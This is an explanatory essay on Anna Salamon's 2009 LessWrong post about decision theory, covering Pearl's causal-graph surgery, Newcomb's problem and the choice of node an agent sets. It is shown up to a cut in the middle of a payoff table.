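# Anna Salamon's 2009 post on causal graphs and the meaning of "could" and "would"

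## The question: what does an agent compute when it considers an action it will not take?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among its options. In most versions, the agent should work out what would happen if it took each option, then take the one with the best expected result. This means it has to assign results even to actions it will not take. In *Decision theory*, a post published on 6 September 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, Anna Salamon examines what the agent computes when it does this. Her answer uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets one variable in a diagram of causes and recomputes what lies downstream. This procedure is definite, but somebody still has to decide which variable stands for the agent's choice. Salamon finds at least three plausible candidates (the action, the physical innards that produce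 it, and the output of the algorithm that the agent runs), and agents built on different candidates sometimes act differently.

### Two test problems

Newcomb's problem involves a very reliable predictor, usually called Omega. Such a predictor is possible in principle, as Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), because brains obey the laws of physics, so a big enough computer could simulate one. Omega sets two boxes in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You can take just the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The contents are fixed before you choose.

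| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But if Omega is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that nearly all the one-boxers in a similar case end up rich, but still holds that they chose irrationally.

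The other test is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs used by a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of 5. In Salamon's version, the other player is Clippy, a stock LessWrong character who cares only about paperclips and so won't cooperate out of sympathy.

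In both problems, something the agent cannot change (the contents of a box, another player's move) may still match what the agent does. Whether the agent should count on the match depends on what it means by "if I one-box" or "if I cooperate". Salamon held from the start that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which sort of counterfactual to use when deciding what they should do.

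### How the post came about

Around August 2008, Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, asked Salamon and Steve Rayhawk to solve Newcomb's problem together without seeing his own unpublished solution. He wanted to gauge their research abilities, give them some practice, and find out whether outsiders would arrive at his theory by themselves, though they had substantial clues from what he and others had already posted. Liron Shapira joined in briefly. They produced a lot of notes, which sat on hard drives for about a year.

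By the time Salamon began writing them up, the competing theories had started to appear in public. In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed what was later called updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent should choose the best output for each input it might receive, without first updating its beliefs on the input it did receive. Yudkowsky followed on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which briefly sketched timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it implements. His full paper on TDT came in 2010.

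Salamon posted an outline of a series on 25 August 2009. She credited most of the content to Yudkowsky, Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, and offered to present it more fully and clearly. The algorithm-output option in her September post is Yudkowsky's, as she states there. Her contribution was to put it next to two alternatives in a common notation, which shows exactly where they differ. She also planned to cover much more, including which kinds of agent would build which other kinds. Only three posts seem to exist: the outline, a post on why "could" and "would" need explaining at all, and the one on Pearl. At the end of that post she announced a comparison of the three options, which she apparently never published.

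### Could, would and should

In the middle post, Salamon defines a Could/Would/Should Algorithm, or CSA, as an algorithm that chooses from a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which are just labeled "could". For each alternative aᵢ it has a number U(aᵢ), the expected payoff it "would" get if it took aᵢ. It searches through these numbers and takes the action with the highest one. The definition doesn't require the numbers to be accurate. A program that is given payoffs of 5, 9 and 2 for three buttons and presses the button with the highest payoff is a CSA even if someone picked the numbers at random.

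Her running example is an AI named Bob, whom you are building to go out and earn as much as possible on your behalf. Should Bob's model of the world contain actions that he could take and results that they would bring? A reader of her draft thought this hardly worth asking, since what other kind of agent is there? Salamon replied with a comparison. Beginning mathematics students add fractions straight across, and when you tell them they can't, they demand to know why not, as though most nice-sounding procedures worked. She wants the burden of proof the other way round. To reduce a concept, in her usage, is to know how to build circuits that compute it and what good will follow from having it. Until someone has done this for "could" and "would", she won't assume that they help. (One commenter, who had made the draft-reader's objection independently, did not find the fractions helpful.)

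She breaks the puzzle into four pieces, the first of which is that CSAs are common. People, some other animals, and plenty of software, such as game-playing and scheduling programs, at least roughly list their options and take the one that looks best, which suggests that this is a useful way to work. One commenter objected that people mostly pick by gut feeling and then bend the deliberation to fit. Another wondered whether the habit had evolved only once, with programmers later copying it from themselves into their programs, in which case "common" is too strong. Both may be right about how common CSAs are, but even one agent that benefits from weighing options needs an explanation.

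Salamon next argues that a CSA doesn't have several real options, because it is a deterministic physical system. It goes through a single sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and some "taking an action". This rules out the explanation that makes the usefulness of CSAs unsurprising to most people, in which an agent has several options it really could take and gets the best one by thinking hard. Rivers and thermostats also go through a single sequence of movements, and they change the world without any coulds. One commenter answered that weighing options is part of the process that produces the action, so an agent without it would be a different agent and might well do worse. That is true, but it doesn't explain why weighing options should produce better actions than some other mechanism. Salamon's outline contains part of an answer. A designer with unlimited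 patience could work out the best response to every situation in advance and give the agent a lookup table, but a chess-playing CSA can wait until it sees the position and use its limited computing power on that one.

The payoffs that a person imagines when considering a chess move presumably have some property that numbers drawn from a hat lack, or imagining them would be useless. Salamon wants to know what that property is and how to build an algorithm whose "woulds" have it. This question turns a general curiosity about agents into a technical problem, and the remaining question, about impossible actions, shows why the problem is hard.

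Before that, several readers doubted that the definition picks out anything. One argued that a planet "should" change its velocity as the law of gravitation prescribes, and "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different masses and positions. If we can redescribe any object this way, then everything is a CSA and there is no other kind of system to compare Bob with. Another commenter answered that the internal dynamics matter, because an agent evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences, and nothing inside a planet does this. A further reply addressed the idea that a planet "prefers" whatever quantity its path minimizes. Physicists can write the same path as the minimum or maximum of many different functions, so calling one of them the planet's preference is as arbitrary as supposing that the planet wants to be a whale.

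Nobody in the thread produced a precise criterion, and the sceptics were right to press for one. Some cases fall awkwardly in between, such as a chess program that follows only fixed rules ("bishop here, three pawns there, move the knight") and never compares moves, though whoever found the rules must have compared many moves first. Still, a search-based chess program stores representations of moves and scores that an engineer could point to, and as far as anyone knows a pebble does not. Clear cases like these are enough for Salamon's question.

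### The butter that nobody heated

Suppose an agent will choose a₁. When it asks what would happen if it took a₂, it is asking about something that will not happen and, if the world is deterministic, cannot happen. All but one of its n "woulds" concern actions like this. So the agent needs a meaning for "if I take a₂" that lets it combine the assumption that it takes a₂ with its other beliefs, without predicting that the laws of physics will break.

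Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, J. Dmitri Gallow describes two claims that both seem true of a choice you have made: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But deterministic laws and the initial conditions together determine what you choose, so a different choice seems to require a change in one or the other. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one of these claims. Gallow argues that rejecting either causes problems for causal decision theory, the view that we should judge an act by what it causes, and proposes a theory that keeps both.

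Elementary logic has a reading of "if" that sidesteps all this, and Salamon uses an example from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* to show why it won't do. On the truth-functional reading, "if A then B" means no more than "either A is false or B is true":

A → B is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B.

Suppose somebody ate a piece of butter yesterday that nobody had ever heated. "If someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted" comes out true because the "if" part is false. But "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would not have melted" comes out true for the same reason. We mean something else when we talk this way, and Goodman's problem is to say when a counterfactual is true and its opposite is false.

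The problem is clear when the example is an agent instead of butter. If the agent is going to take a₁, then "if I take a₂, I get a million dollars" and "if I take a₂, I get nothing" are both true on this reading. Any number could go in the column for U(a₂), so the agent is again picking payoffs at random.

Nobody notices the problem in chess, because the game makes clear what to keep fixed and what to assume. You suppose that you move the knight, keep the rules and the position of the other pieces, and assume that your opponent will make the best available reply. One commenter pointed out that this works only because it specifies which facts you may use. In general, when you suppose something that contradicts what is true, you must say which other facts to change or ignore, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Salamon thinks it would be very hard to capture everything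 that people mean by "would have", so she settles for a formalism in which some counterfactuals have an exact meaning. Later researchers kept working on the harder problem. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein call counterfactuals with a logically impossible "if" part counterpossibles, and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs them.

### Are the options counterfactual at all?

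Some readers thought Salamon had invented the difficulty. One objected, in a comment on the September post, that an agent does not need to reason about impossible events. It only has to work out where each of its possible actions would lead, and until it decides, all of them are possible because none contradicts anything it knows. Someone replied that all but one are still impossible. The two sides were using "possible" in different senses. Something can be possible for all one knows (epistemically possible) without being possible in fact (metaphysically possible). The discussion then turned to quantum mechanics, and to the suggestion that several of the actions might really happen if the world keeps branching. A defender of Salamon's framing answered that a procedure that gives a different output is a different procedure, wherever it runs, just as a sum that comes to 5 is no longer 1 + 1.

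The same objection had come up under her previous post, where a reply that other commenters credit to Yudkowsky made it more precise: the agent must lack knowledge of which action is best. An agent that does whatever it is convinced it will do would shoot itself if you told it that it was about to. Another commenter compared a calculator built to display "whatever I display for 2 + 2", which is correct no matter what it displays, with one built to display the answer to 2 + 2. The objector protested that agents needn't believe what people tell them. That is fair, but it doesn't address the calculator comparison, which shows that predicting what you will do is a different task from working out what you should do.

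*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* later raised a similar objection. It starts, as Salamon does, from the premise that given exactly what happened, nothing else was possible, and concludes that we should therefore focus more on the agent's state of knowledge and less on the world itself. This view has considerable merit because it explains, without paradox, how an agent can consider an action it won't take, and also why deliberation has to come before the agent knows the result.

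It doesn't tell the agent how to fill in the numbers, as one commenter's small example shows. Suppose the options are x = −1, 0 and 10, and the agent wants the x that makes F(x) largest. It can't compute F(10) itself without choosing 10, so it computes Fₛ(10), where Fₛ is its model of F, and does the same for the other two values before choosing any. There is nothing strange about evaluating a model at a value you will end up rejecting. But somebody has to build the model, and in Newcomb's problem Fₛ could reasonably take either of two forms. Even an agent that knows it has not yet decided must settle whether supposing that it takes one box also means supposing that it gets the million dollars.

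## Working out a "would" by setting a node in a causal graph

Salamon builds the agent's model from Pearl's causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing directly to it. A variable without parents has a fixed distribution. In the example from *Decision theory*, the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach.

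Suppose you want to know whether more people would have gone to the beach if last Wednesday had been sunny. Salamon's procedure has three steps:

1. Take the probability distributions that come with the graph.
2. Do surgery. Leave the day at Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season (because it is a parent of the node you have just set), and keep every other distribution as it was.
3. Compute the resulting distribution over the number of beach-goers.

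Setting a node by surgery lets you suppose something false without contradicting yourself. One commenter missed this addition to earlier logics and saw only a lot of independence assumptions. If your model has an equation that makes last Wednesday cloudy and you simply add "it was sunny", you get a contradiction, from which anything follows, as in Goodman's butter example. Surgery avoids this by deleting the equation before putting in the new value. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, notes that Simon and Rescher came close to the same definition in 1966 but couldn't remove the contradiction because they had no operation for deleting an equation.

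The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob is on high, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To set the flame to low, you replace the flame's equation with "flame = low" and keep all the others. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob is still on high, because changing a variable affects only the variables downstream of it.

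### The formula, and the beach with numbers

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write surgery as a formula. Before surgery, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of variable i, paᵢ stands for the values of its parents, and P(xᵢ | paᵢ) is the probability of the one given the other. If you set variable j to the value b, the remaining variables have the distribution

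P(all variables except xⱼ | do(xⱼ = b)) = ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), with xⱼ = b wherever xⱼ appears among the parents.

The product skips j, so it no longer includes the factor P(xⱼ | paⱼ), which described how the variable's causes influenced it. Every other factor stays, and the factors for the variable's children now use the value b. You can't do this with probabilities alone, because you need the arrows to know which factor to drop.

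The post has no numbers, so the ones in this example are made up. Summer and winter are equally likely, and the chance of sun is 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter. The season also affects the crowd directly, through an arrow that Salamon's graph lacks. On a sunny Wednesday, the chance that the beach is crowded is 0.7 in summer and 0.2 in winter.

If somebody tells you that a certain Wednesday was sunny, you should change your mind about the season too. This is conditioning. The chance of summer rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the chance of a crowded beach is

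0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Surgery drops the factor that ties the weather to the season. The sunshine then carries no news about the season, and summer stays at 0.5:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The extra 0.15 comes from sunshine being a sign of summer, but making the sun shine would not make it summer. In Salamon's own graph, the season affects the crowd only through the weather, so the two methods agree. Her example therefore shows how to do surgery, but not a case where surgery changes the answer.

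Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives examples of why people should set the node for an action rather than condition on it. If people conditioned on their own actions, patients would avoid the doctor to lower the chance that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to keep storms away.

### "Would" and "would have"

A commenter on Salamon's post objected that she had described interventions, which differ from what Pearl calls counterfactuals. Someone who is about to take an aspirin and wonders whether their headache will go away is asking about an intervention, and wants P(headache | do(aspirin)). If they took the aspirin an hour ago, feel fine, and wonder whether the headache would have lasted without it, they are asking a counterfactual question. They know that they took the aspirin and that the headache went away, and they have to combine these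 facts with the supposition that they didn't take it.

Pearl's procedure for the second kind of question starts with a step that Salamon's lacks, in which you update your beliefs about the background conditions using everything you know about what happened (abduction). You then set the variable (action) and compute the result (prediction).

Say you know that last Wednesday was in fact cloudy. The chance that it was winter is then (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Keep that figure, set the weather to sunny, and the chance of a crowded beach is

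0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30.

All three answers come from the same sum and differ only in the chance of summer that goes into it.

| Question | Method | Chance of summer | Chance of a crowded beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was sunny on Wednesday. Was the beach crowded? | Conditioning | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| If we made a Wednesday sunny, would the beach be crowded? | Surgery | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Last Wednesday was cloudy. If it had been sunny, would the beach have been crowded? | Updating, then surgery | 0.2 | 0.30 |

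The commenter was right about Salamon's sentence, which is about a Wednesday that has already happened. Its claim that there would have been *more* beach-goers also compares the imagined crowd with the real one. If you know how big the real crowd was, you should update on that too, which can take more information than the graph contains. *What is a counterfactual* explains that you need to know which random events would come out the same if you reran history with one change, for example, whether a die would land on the same number.

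Counterfactuals are also harder to test. You can estimate the average effect of a drug by giving it to people at random. According to Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), causal graphs yield such averages while "invoking no counterfactuals whatsoever". But no trial can directly measure what fraction of the patients who recovered on the drug would have stayed ill without it, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

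For a choice not yet made, the correction changes very little. An agent that is still deciding has not seen itself act, so it has no observation of the action for the supposition to contradict. It should still use what it does know (if it is January, put in winter), but Salamon says in the comments that her agents set their node after updating on their information. With that included, her procedure and Pearl's give the same answer. Pearl himself uses the forward-looking kind of "would" for decisions, and tells the agent to choose the x that maximizes

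EU(x) = Σ_y P(Y_x = y) U(y),

where U(y) is how much the agent values outcome y, and P(Y_x = y) is the probability that y would come about if the agent did x.

The difference also matters when looking back on a decision. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the example of Pete Carroll, the football coach whose team lost the Super Bowl after an intercepted pass. Watching the tape, Carroll may wonder how the game would have gone if he had called a running play. The tape shows things he didn't know when he called the pass, and a good answer about that particular game should use them.

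### Missing parents and missing English

The weather node has a parent, but the node that the agent sets in Salamon's graphs of Newcomb's problem never does. A reader asked whether this was a coincidence. Salamon replied that you always cut the arrows into a node before setting it, so you would ignore any parents you drew. The reader had assumed the diagrams showed everything the agent looks at, but they show the graph after the arrows are cut.

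Leaving the parents out also makes the arithmetic easier, because setting a node that has no parents gives the same result as conditioning on it. But the agent then has to treat its choice as uncorrelated with everything except the effects of that choice. For example, an agent that sets its action must treat the action as uncorrelated with what Omega believes about it, so it matters a lot which node the agent sets.

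Salamon admits in a footnote that she skips the step of translating an English "if" into a list of variables to set. This is easy for "if last Wednesday had been sunny", but the formalism restricts what can follow the "if". According to Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, you may suppose only that one or more variables take particular values. This rules out "if it had been sunny or a public holiday", and also "if it had been some day other than Wednesday" unless you first say which day. It is also unclear which variable to set for "if I took one box", which could be a claim about your arm, your brain or the program you run.

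### Is acting a kind of surgery?

Surgery, used so far only to calculate, may also describe what happens when somebody acts. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between conditioning on an event E and conditioning on an event I, which is an action to bring E about. Imagine a machine that clears the sky, and somebody who flips a coin to decide whether to switch it on. Learning that the sun is shining makes summer more likely, but learning that the machine has been switched on does not, so conditioning on that gives 0.45 again.

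Causal decision theorists disagree with evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it is evidence for. On Glymour and Meek's view, both can use the same rule, which is to condition on what you do and maximize expected value. They disagree about whether a decision works like the machine. If deciding to take both boxes is an outside influence on your action, the decision is no evidence of what Omega predicted, and you may as well have the extra $1,000. Huber supports this reading by proving that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities, given rich enough evidence. Glymour and Meek's causal decision theory then becomes a kind of evidential decision theory, for agents whose evidence includes the fact that they are bringing about the act themselves.

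Pearl went further in 2021, writing that a rational agent should maximize expected utility under do(X = x) and that causal inference research "has settled this debate". The research has settled how to compute the effects of an intervention once you have the graph, but not whether a choice is an intervention. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) gives three reasons to doubt that it is.

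There may be no intervention available. In a causal model, an intervention requires an influence on the action that comes from outside the graph and is independent of the action's other causes. Suppose your disposition completely determines whether you take one box, and Omega sometimes errs, but only because it reads dispositions imperfectly. Then nothing else influences your action, so there is no such event as do(one-box). You still have a choice to make, and so does a robot in the same position. Salamon's agents are in this position because they are deterministic.

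Stern comes to a similar conclusion about a predictor that could not be wrong. Any outside influence on your action would sometimes break the match with the prediction, so there can't be any such influence. But you don't know the prediction, and you know that you can get the million only by taking one box. So Stern thinks people should sometimes regard themselves as intervening and sometimes not, and that they may be unsure which.

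Even where interventions exist, they may have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles occasionally make you grab one box. The fluctuations are independent of your disposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But it would be odd to assess one-boxing by asking what you should expect when a muscle spasm makes you do it.

Schwarz takes the last objection from Stern, and it works even if every choice is an intervention. Say you are sure that your intervention I has no effect on an outcome O, but you don't know the chances. On hypothesis H₁, I and O each have a chance of 0.9. On H₂, each has a chance of 0.1. They are independent on both hypotheses, and you think that the hypotheses are equally likely, so your probability for O is 0.5. Now condition on I. Since I is much more likely on H₁, your probability for H₁ rises to 0.9,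 and your probability for O becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If you want O, you now have a reason to bring about I, even though you are certain it won't help. This repeats the barometer mistake, which conditioning on an intervention was supposed to prevent.

Stern reports a possible reply from the philosopher James Joyce, that an agent whose beliefs link its choice to something it cannot affect isn't really making a decision. Stern finds this hard to justify, and so it is. The agent is sure that its choice is an intervention and merely doesn't know some chances, which describes nearly everyone. Stern's own repair is to work out the value of an act A separately on each causal hypothesis K, then average using the probabilities you had before supposing the act:

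EU(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) Σ_O Cr(O | do(A), K) V(O)

Cr is the agent's degree of belief, and V is the value of an outcome. In the example, both hypotheses keep their weight of 0.5, so O stays at 0.5 whatever you do.

Schwarz accepts the repair but argues that it makes do(A) unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and ordinary conditioning within each already favours taking both boxes. This is more or less the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms worked out around 1980, with causal models added. In the beach example, conditioning on sun within summer and winter separately, then weighting each season by 0.5, also gives 0.45 without any surgery. But the cases have to be split correctly, because lumping the seasons together and conditioning on sun gives 0.60 again. Huber raises a related worry about Stern's version, whose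 advice can also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

These objections count against treating do(A) as an event in the world that an agent can learn about and condition on. Salamon's procedure doesn't need that, because it only changes a model. A deterministic robot can delete an equation in its own graph and work out what follows without any outside interference. Surgery can also handle the unknown chances, as long as the agent puts them in the graph. If the agent draws the choice between H₁ and H₂ as a parent of both I and O, setting I cuts the arrow from that parent to I. The two hypotheses then stay equally likely, and the probability of O remains 0.5.

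## Which node to set: the action, the agent's innards, or the output of its algorithm

An agent that works out its "woulds" by surgery on a causal graph has to choose which node to set. The graphs of Salamon's three kinds of agent may differ in several ways, but as a commenter under *Decision theory* points out, the only necessary difference is which node the agent sets.

### The action

In Salamon's first graph of Newcomb's problem, "my action" has no parents, and its only arrow goes to the payoff. Omega's prediction determines what is in the opaque box, which also affects the payoff. A "could" is a state of the action node (take one box, or take both). To get the "would", the agent sets that node and leaves the prediction at whatever probability it already had.

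Let p be the probability that Omega predicted one-boxing. Then

EU(one-box) = 1,000,000p
EU(two-box) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more for every p, so Omega's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. Salamon says that this agent is a causal decision theorist, if she understands causal decision theory correctly. She seems to be right, since *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes the theory as surgery on the action node.

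The best argument for setting the action comes from cases where the action is only a symptom. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, which protects slightly against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% and 11% do. If your chance of having the gene is g, setting the action to chewing lowers your risk by 0.10g + 0.03(1 − g), which is positive for any g. Chewers as a group still die far more often because most of them have the gene, so an agent that conditioned on its own action might avoid the gum and lose the protection.

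In Newcomb's problem, the same independence gives odd forecasts. If p is 0.5, the agent expects $501,000 from two-boxing, but two-boxers average $11,000. Yudkowsky complained about this in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which defends a successor to his theory, says the causal agent goes wrong because it leaves its own decision function out of its model. But a causal agent that knows it will two-box can lower p to 0.01. It then correctly expects $11,000 and still prefers two-boxing, because it thinks one-boxing would have brought $10,000. Its opponents think one-boxing would have brought $990,000, so the two sides disagree only about what would have happened if the agent had one-boxed.

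Causal theorists' standard explanation for why they end up poorer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that this unusual case rewards irrationality. They say one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper. As Yudkowsky reports the argument, Omega might as well pay people for believing that the sky is green. Causal theorists accept that somebody who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because it will cause a favourable prediction. But they hold that once the boxes are full or empty, it is still rational to take both.

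The comparison with the green sky is not quite fair. Somebody who pays you to hold a belief is paying for a way of thinking, but Omega pays according to which boxes you take. An agent that one-boxes because it always takes the first option in alphabetical order also gets the million. A causal theorist can reply that Omega penalizes the correct choice, where "correct" means earning the most from the boxes as they stand. This reply is consistent and explains the causal theorist's position, but it gives one-boxers no reason to adopt it, because they reject that standard.

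### The innards

Salamon's second option is to set "my innards", the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its actions. They cause the action, and they also cause Omega's prediction, because Omega scans them. Each "could" is a different state of the circuitry. The agent looks for the best circuitry it could have, and the action follows from that circuitry.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time,

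EU(one-boxing innards) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
EU(two-boxing innards) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Omega doesn't have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with probability q, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000q > 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, which simplifies to q > 0.5005.

This graph has only ordinary physical arrows, and the agent can use it without assuming that its choice affects the past. It also gives the right answer to the gum problem. If the gene makes people chew by shaping their innards, setting the innards cuts the link to the gene, so the agent chews.

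But the circuitry that Omega scanned already exists, so the agent is "choosing" something already in place (the quotation marks are Salamon's). The agent must also decide at what time to imagine the circuitry being different, which the graph doesn't specify and which can change the answer. One commenter described an Omega that only looks at the dot on your forehead. A red dot marks a fault that makes people answer "one box" to everything, a blue dot marks a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has two-boxed so far. The commenter thought that agents following any of the theories under discussion would two-box, since your choice doesn't change your dot. Someone replied that an innards agent might still one-box, because it could imagine its innards being different before Omega adopted the rule. If there were enough similar agents around, Omega might then have adopted another rule.

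### Spohn's version for causal theorists

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he later came to find the complaint that irrationality is rewarded self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He says the usual graph leaves out the decision, meaning the beliefs and desires that end in an intention to act. If you add a node for it, with arrows to both the action and the prediction, then deciding to one-box helps cause the million in the ordinary way.

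His stronger example is Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn answers that the scientist asked you to decide *before midnight*. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth a few hours of illness. So you decide to drink, and at noon you do it without reconsidering.

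Someone might object that there is a common cause further back, such as a personality trait that shapes your decision and that the predictor also detects. Ellery Eells drew the graph this way in 1982 and concluded that you should two-box, because once you know your own decision situation, your action gives you no further evidence about the prediction. Spohn's graph differs only in making the decision itself the common cause. He accepts that his argument works only if decisions can have effects other than the actions they lead to, but thinks they plainly do, since we read people's intentions in their faces and gestures.

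The technical part of the argument shows how one-boxing can still be rational after you remove the decision node from the graph again. Normally, when you delete a common cause, you draw an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. In Newcomb's problem, that arrow would run from the prediction to the action, and surgery on the action would cut it. Spohn therefore reverses the arrow and calls it a "shadow arrow", meaning a trace of the deleted decision node rather than a backward cause. He argues that it shouldn't matter whether a side effect of the decision comes before or after the action. That is reasonable if you accept his fuller graph, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

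Spohn's decision node is close to the agent's innards in Salamon's post, since both are physical causes of the action and of the prediction. But Spohn's node requires a decision before Omega predicts, and most people facing Newcomb's problem haven't thought about the problem by then. Spohn suggests that they were committed all along and discover this by deliberating, just as you may discover that you have always believed there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Salamon's node doesn't require an early decision, because Omega can scan the agent's circuitry whether or not the agent has decided. But it is odd to speak of choosing circuitry that was already there.

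### The output of the algorithm

Salamon's third option, from Yudkowsky, is to set the output of the algorithm that the agent runs. This node has arrows to the agent's action, to the beliefs of anyone who accurately predicts the agent, and to the decisions of similar agents in similar situations. Each "could" is a possible output. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one-box" changes both the action and the prediction, so the expected payoffs are the same as when setting the innards, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

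Yudkowsky's argument for putting the result of a computation in a causal graph starts with what you should believe, before any question of choice. Suppose you put copies of a letter in two envelopes and send one to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone who hasn't read the letter can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the one on Mars, but someone who read it before you sealed the envelopes learns nothing new. In causal graphs generally, if neither of two things affects the other and you know all their common causes, any uncertainty you still have about one must be independent of your uncertainty about the other, unless you have observed something they both affect.

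Suppose you instead send one calculator to Mars and one to Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456, after inspecting every part of them. You know everything physical they have in common, but if you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you don't know what they will display. If the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus. The displays are still correlated, which the rule forbids. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph lacks a common parent, a node for the unknown result of 123 × 456.

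In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a bet. You set two calculators to compute 678 × 987, and somebody reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You think each display is equally likely to show either number. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of the first calculator showing 669,186 and the second 669,168, so a bet paying $100 on that result would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

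*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* applies the argument to Newcomb's problem. Suppose you have read your own source code and seen that Omega has a copy and plans to run it. You still don't know what you will decide, and your choice is still correlated with Omega's. No physical fact remains to explain the correlation, so the common parent must be the output of your computation.

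Several commenters on Salamon's post disliked the phrase "Platonic computation", and one compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning. Another said that we don't need a Platonic plant to explain why two plants look alike, and that we should likewise compare two thinking processes directly. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that computations exist in some Platonic realm. The node represents our ignorance of a result, and an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs wouldn't need it. This answers the worry about phlogiston, but we still need to know when two physical processes count as running the same computation.

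The calculators show that some graphs need a logical node, but not that an agent should set it. A causal theorist could put the node in the graph and still do surgery on the action, and Yudkowsky says you can use his diagrams without accepting his decision rule. So the argument for setting the output has to depend on how well agents do when they set it.

An agent that does this also has to use surgery, because ordinary inference about its own output can go wrong. Suppose option A₇ is worth 7 and A₆ is worth 6. The agent assumes that it picks A₆, remembers that it always picks the best option, and infers that A₆ is worth at least 7. Surgery blocks this inference by cutting the output off from the reasons that would normally produce it.

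### Clippy, who cannot scan the agent

Setting the agent's innards and setting its algorithm's output give different recommendations in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against Clippy, when Clippy cannot examine the agent. The payoffs are again 5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 6 to 0 in favour of a lone defector.

Suppose the agent sets its action, and let r be the probability that Clippy cooperates. Clippy can't see the agent's circuitry, so r also stays the same when the agent sets its innards. If the agent instead sets its algorithm's output, it has to consider whether Clippy runs the same algorithm. Let s be the probability that Clippy does, and let r now be the probability that Clippy cooperates if it runs a different one.

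| Node set | Cooperate | Defect | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5r | 6r + (1 − r) = 5r + 1 | −1 |
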